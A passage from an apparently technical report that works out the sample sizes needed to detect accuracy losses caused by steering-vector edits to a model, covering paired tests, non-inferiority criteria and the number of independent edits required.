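n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33) / 0.03²

or about 3,760. Pairing therefore cuts the total from about 7,520 answers to 1,740. The advantage shrinks when steering changes more answers, as it may in written mathematics.

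| Share of answers that change | Questions for a paired test |
|---|---|
| 5% | 430 |
| 10% | 870 |
| 20% | 1,740 |
| 30% | 2,610 |

Benchmarks of 100 questions are too small to settle the matter, because they would detect a true loss of 3 points only about 15% of the time. If 10 answers change, a split of eight losses to two gains is not significant (p = 0.11), and reaching the 5% level takes at least nine losses. Raj's mathematics test has only 64 questions. If 20% of the answers changed, a test of that size could reliably detect only losses of about 16 points or more, which helps explain why 42 of the 56 cases were undecided despite an average loss of 10 points.

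To show that an edit is harmless, the whole 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy should lie above −3 points. A non-significant loss is not enough, because a small test can miss even a large loss. If the edit has no effect on accuracy and 10% of answers change, an 80% chance of meeting this criterion takes about 870 questions, the same number needed to detect a 3-point loss. Testing five capabilities and dividing the 5% false-alarm rate among them raises the number needed to detect a loss to about 1,300 questions per capability.

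Extra questions make the estimate for one edit more precise, but they don't replace extra edits, because Prediction A is about steering vectors in general and the sample is therefore the set of vectors. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 between predicted and measured side effects takes about 85 independent edits, and applying 85 coefficients to the same vector would not count as 85 independent edits.
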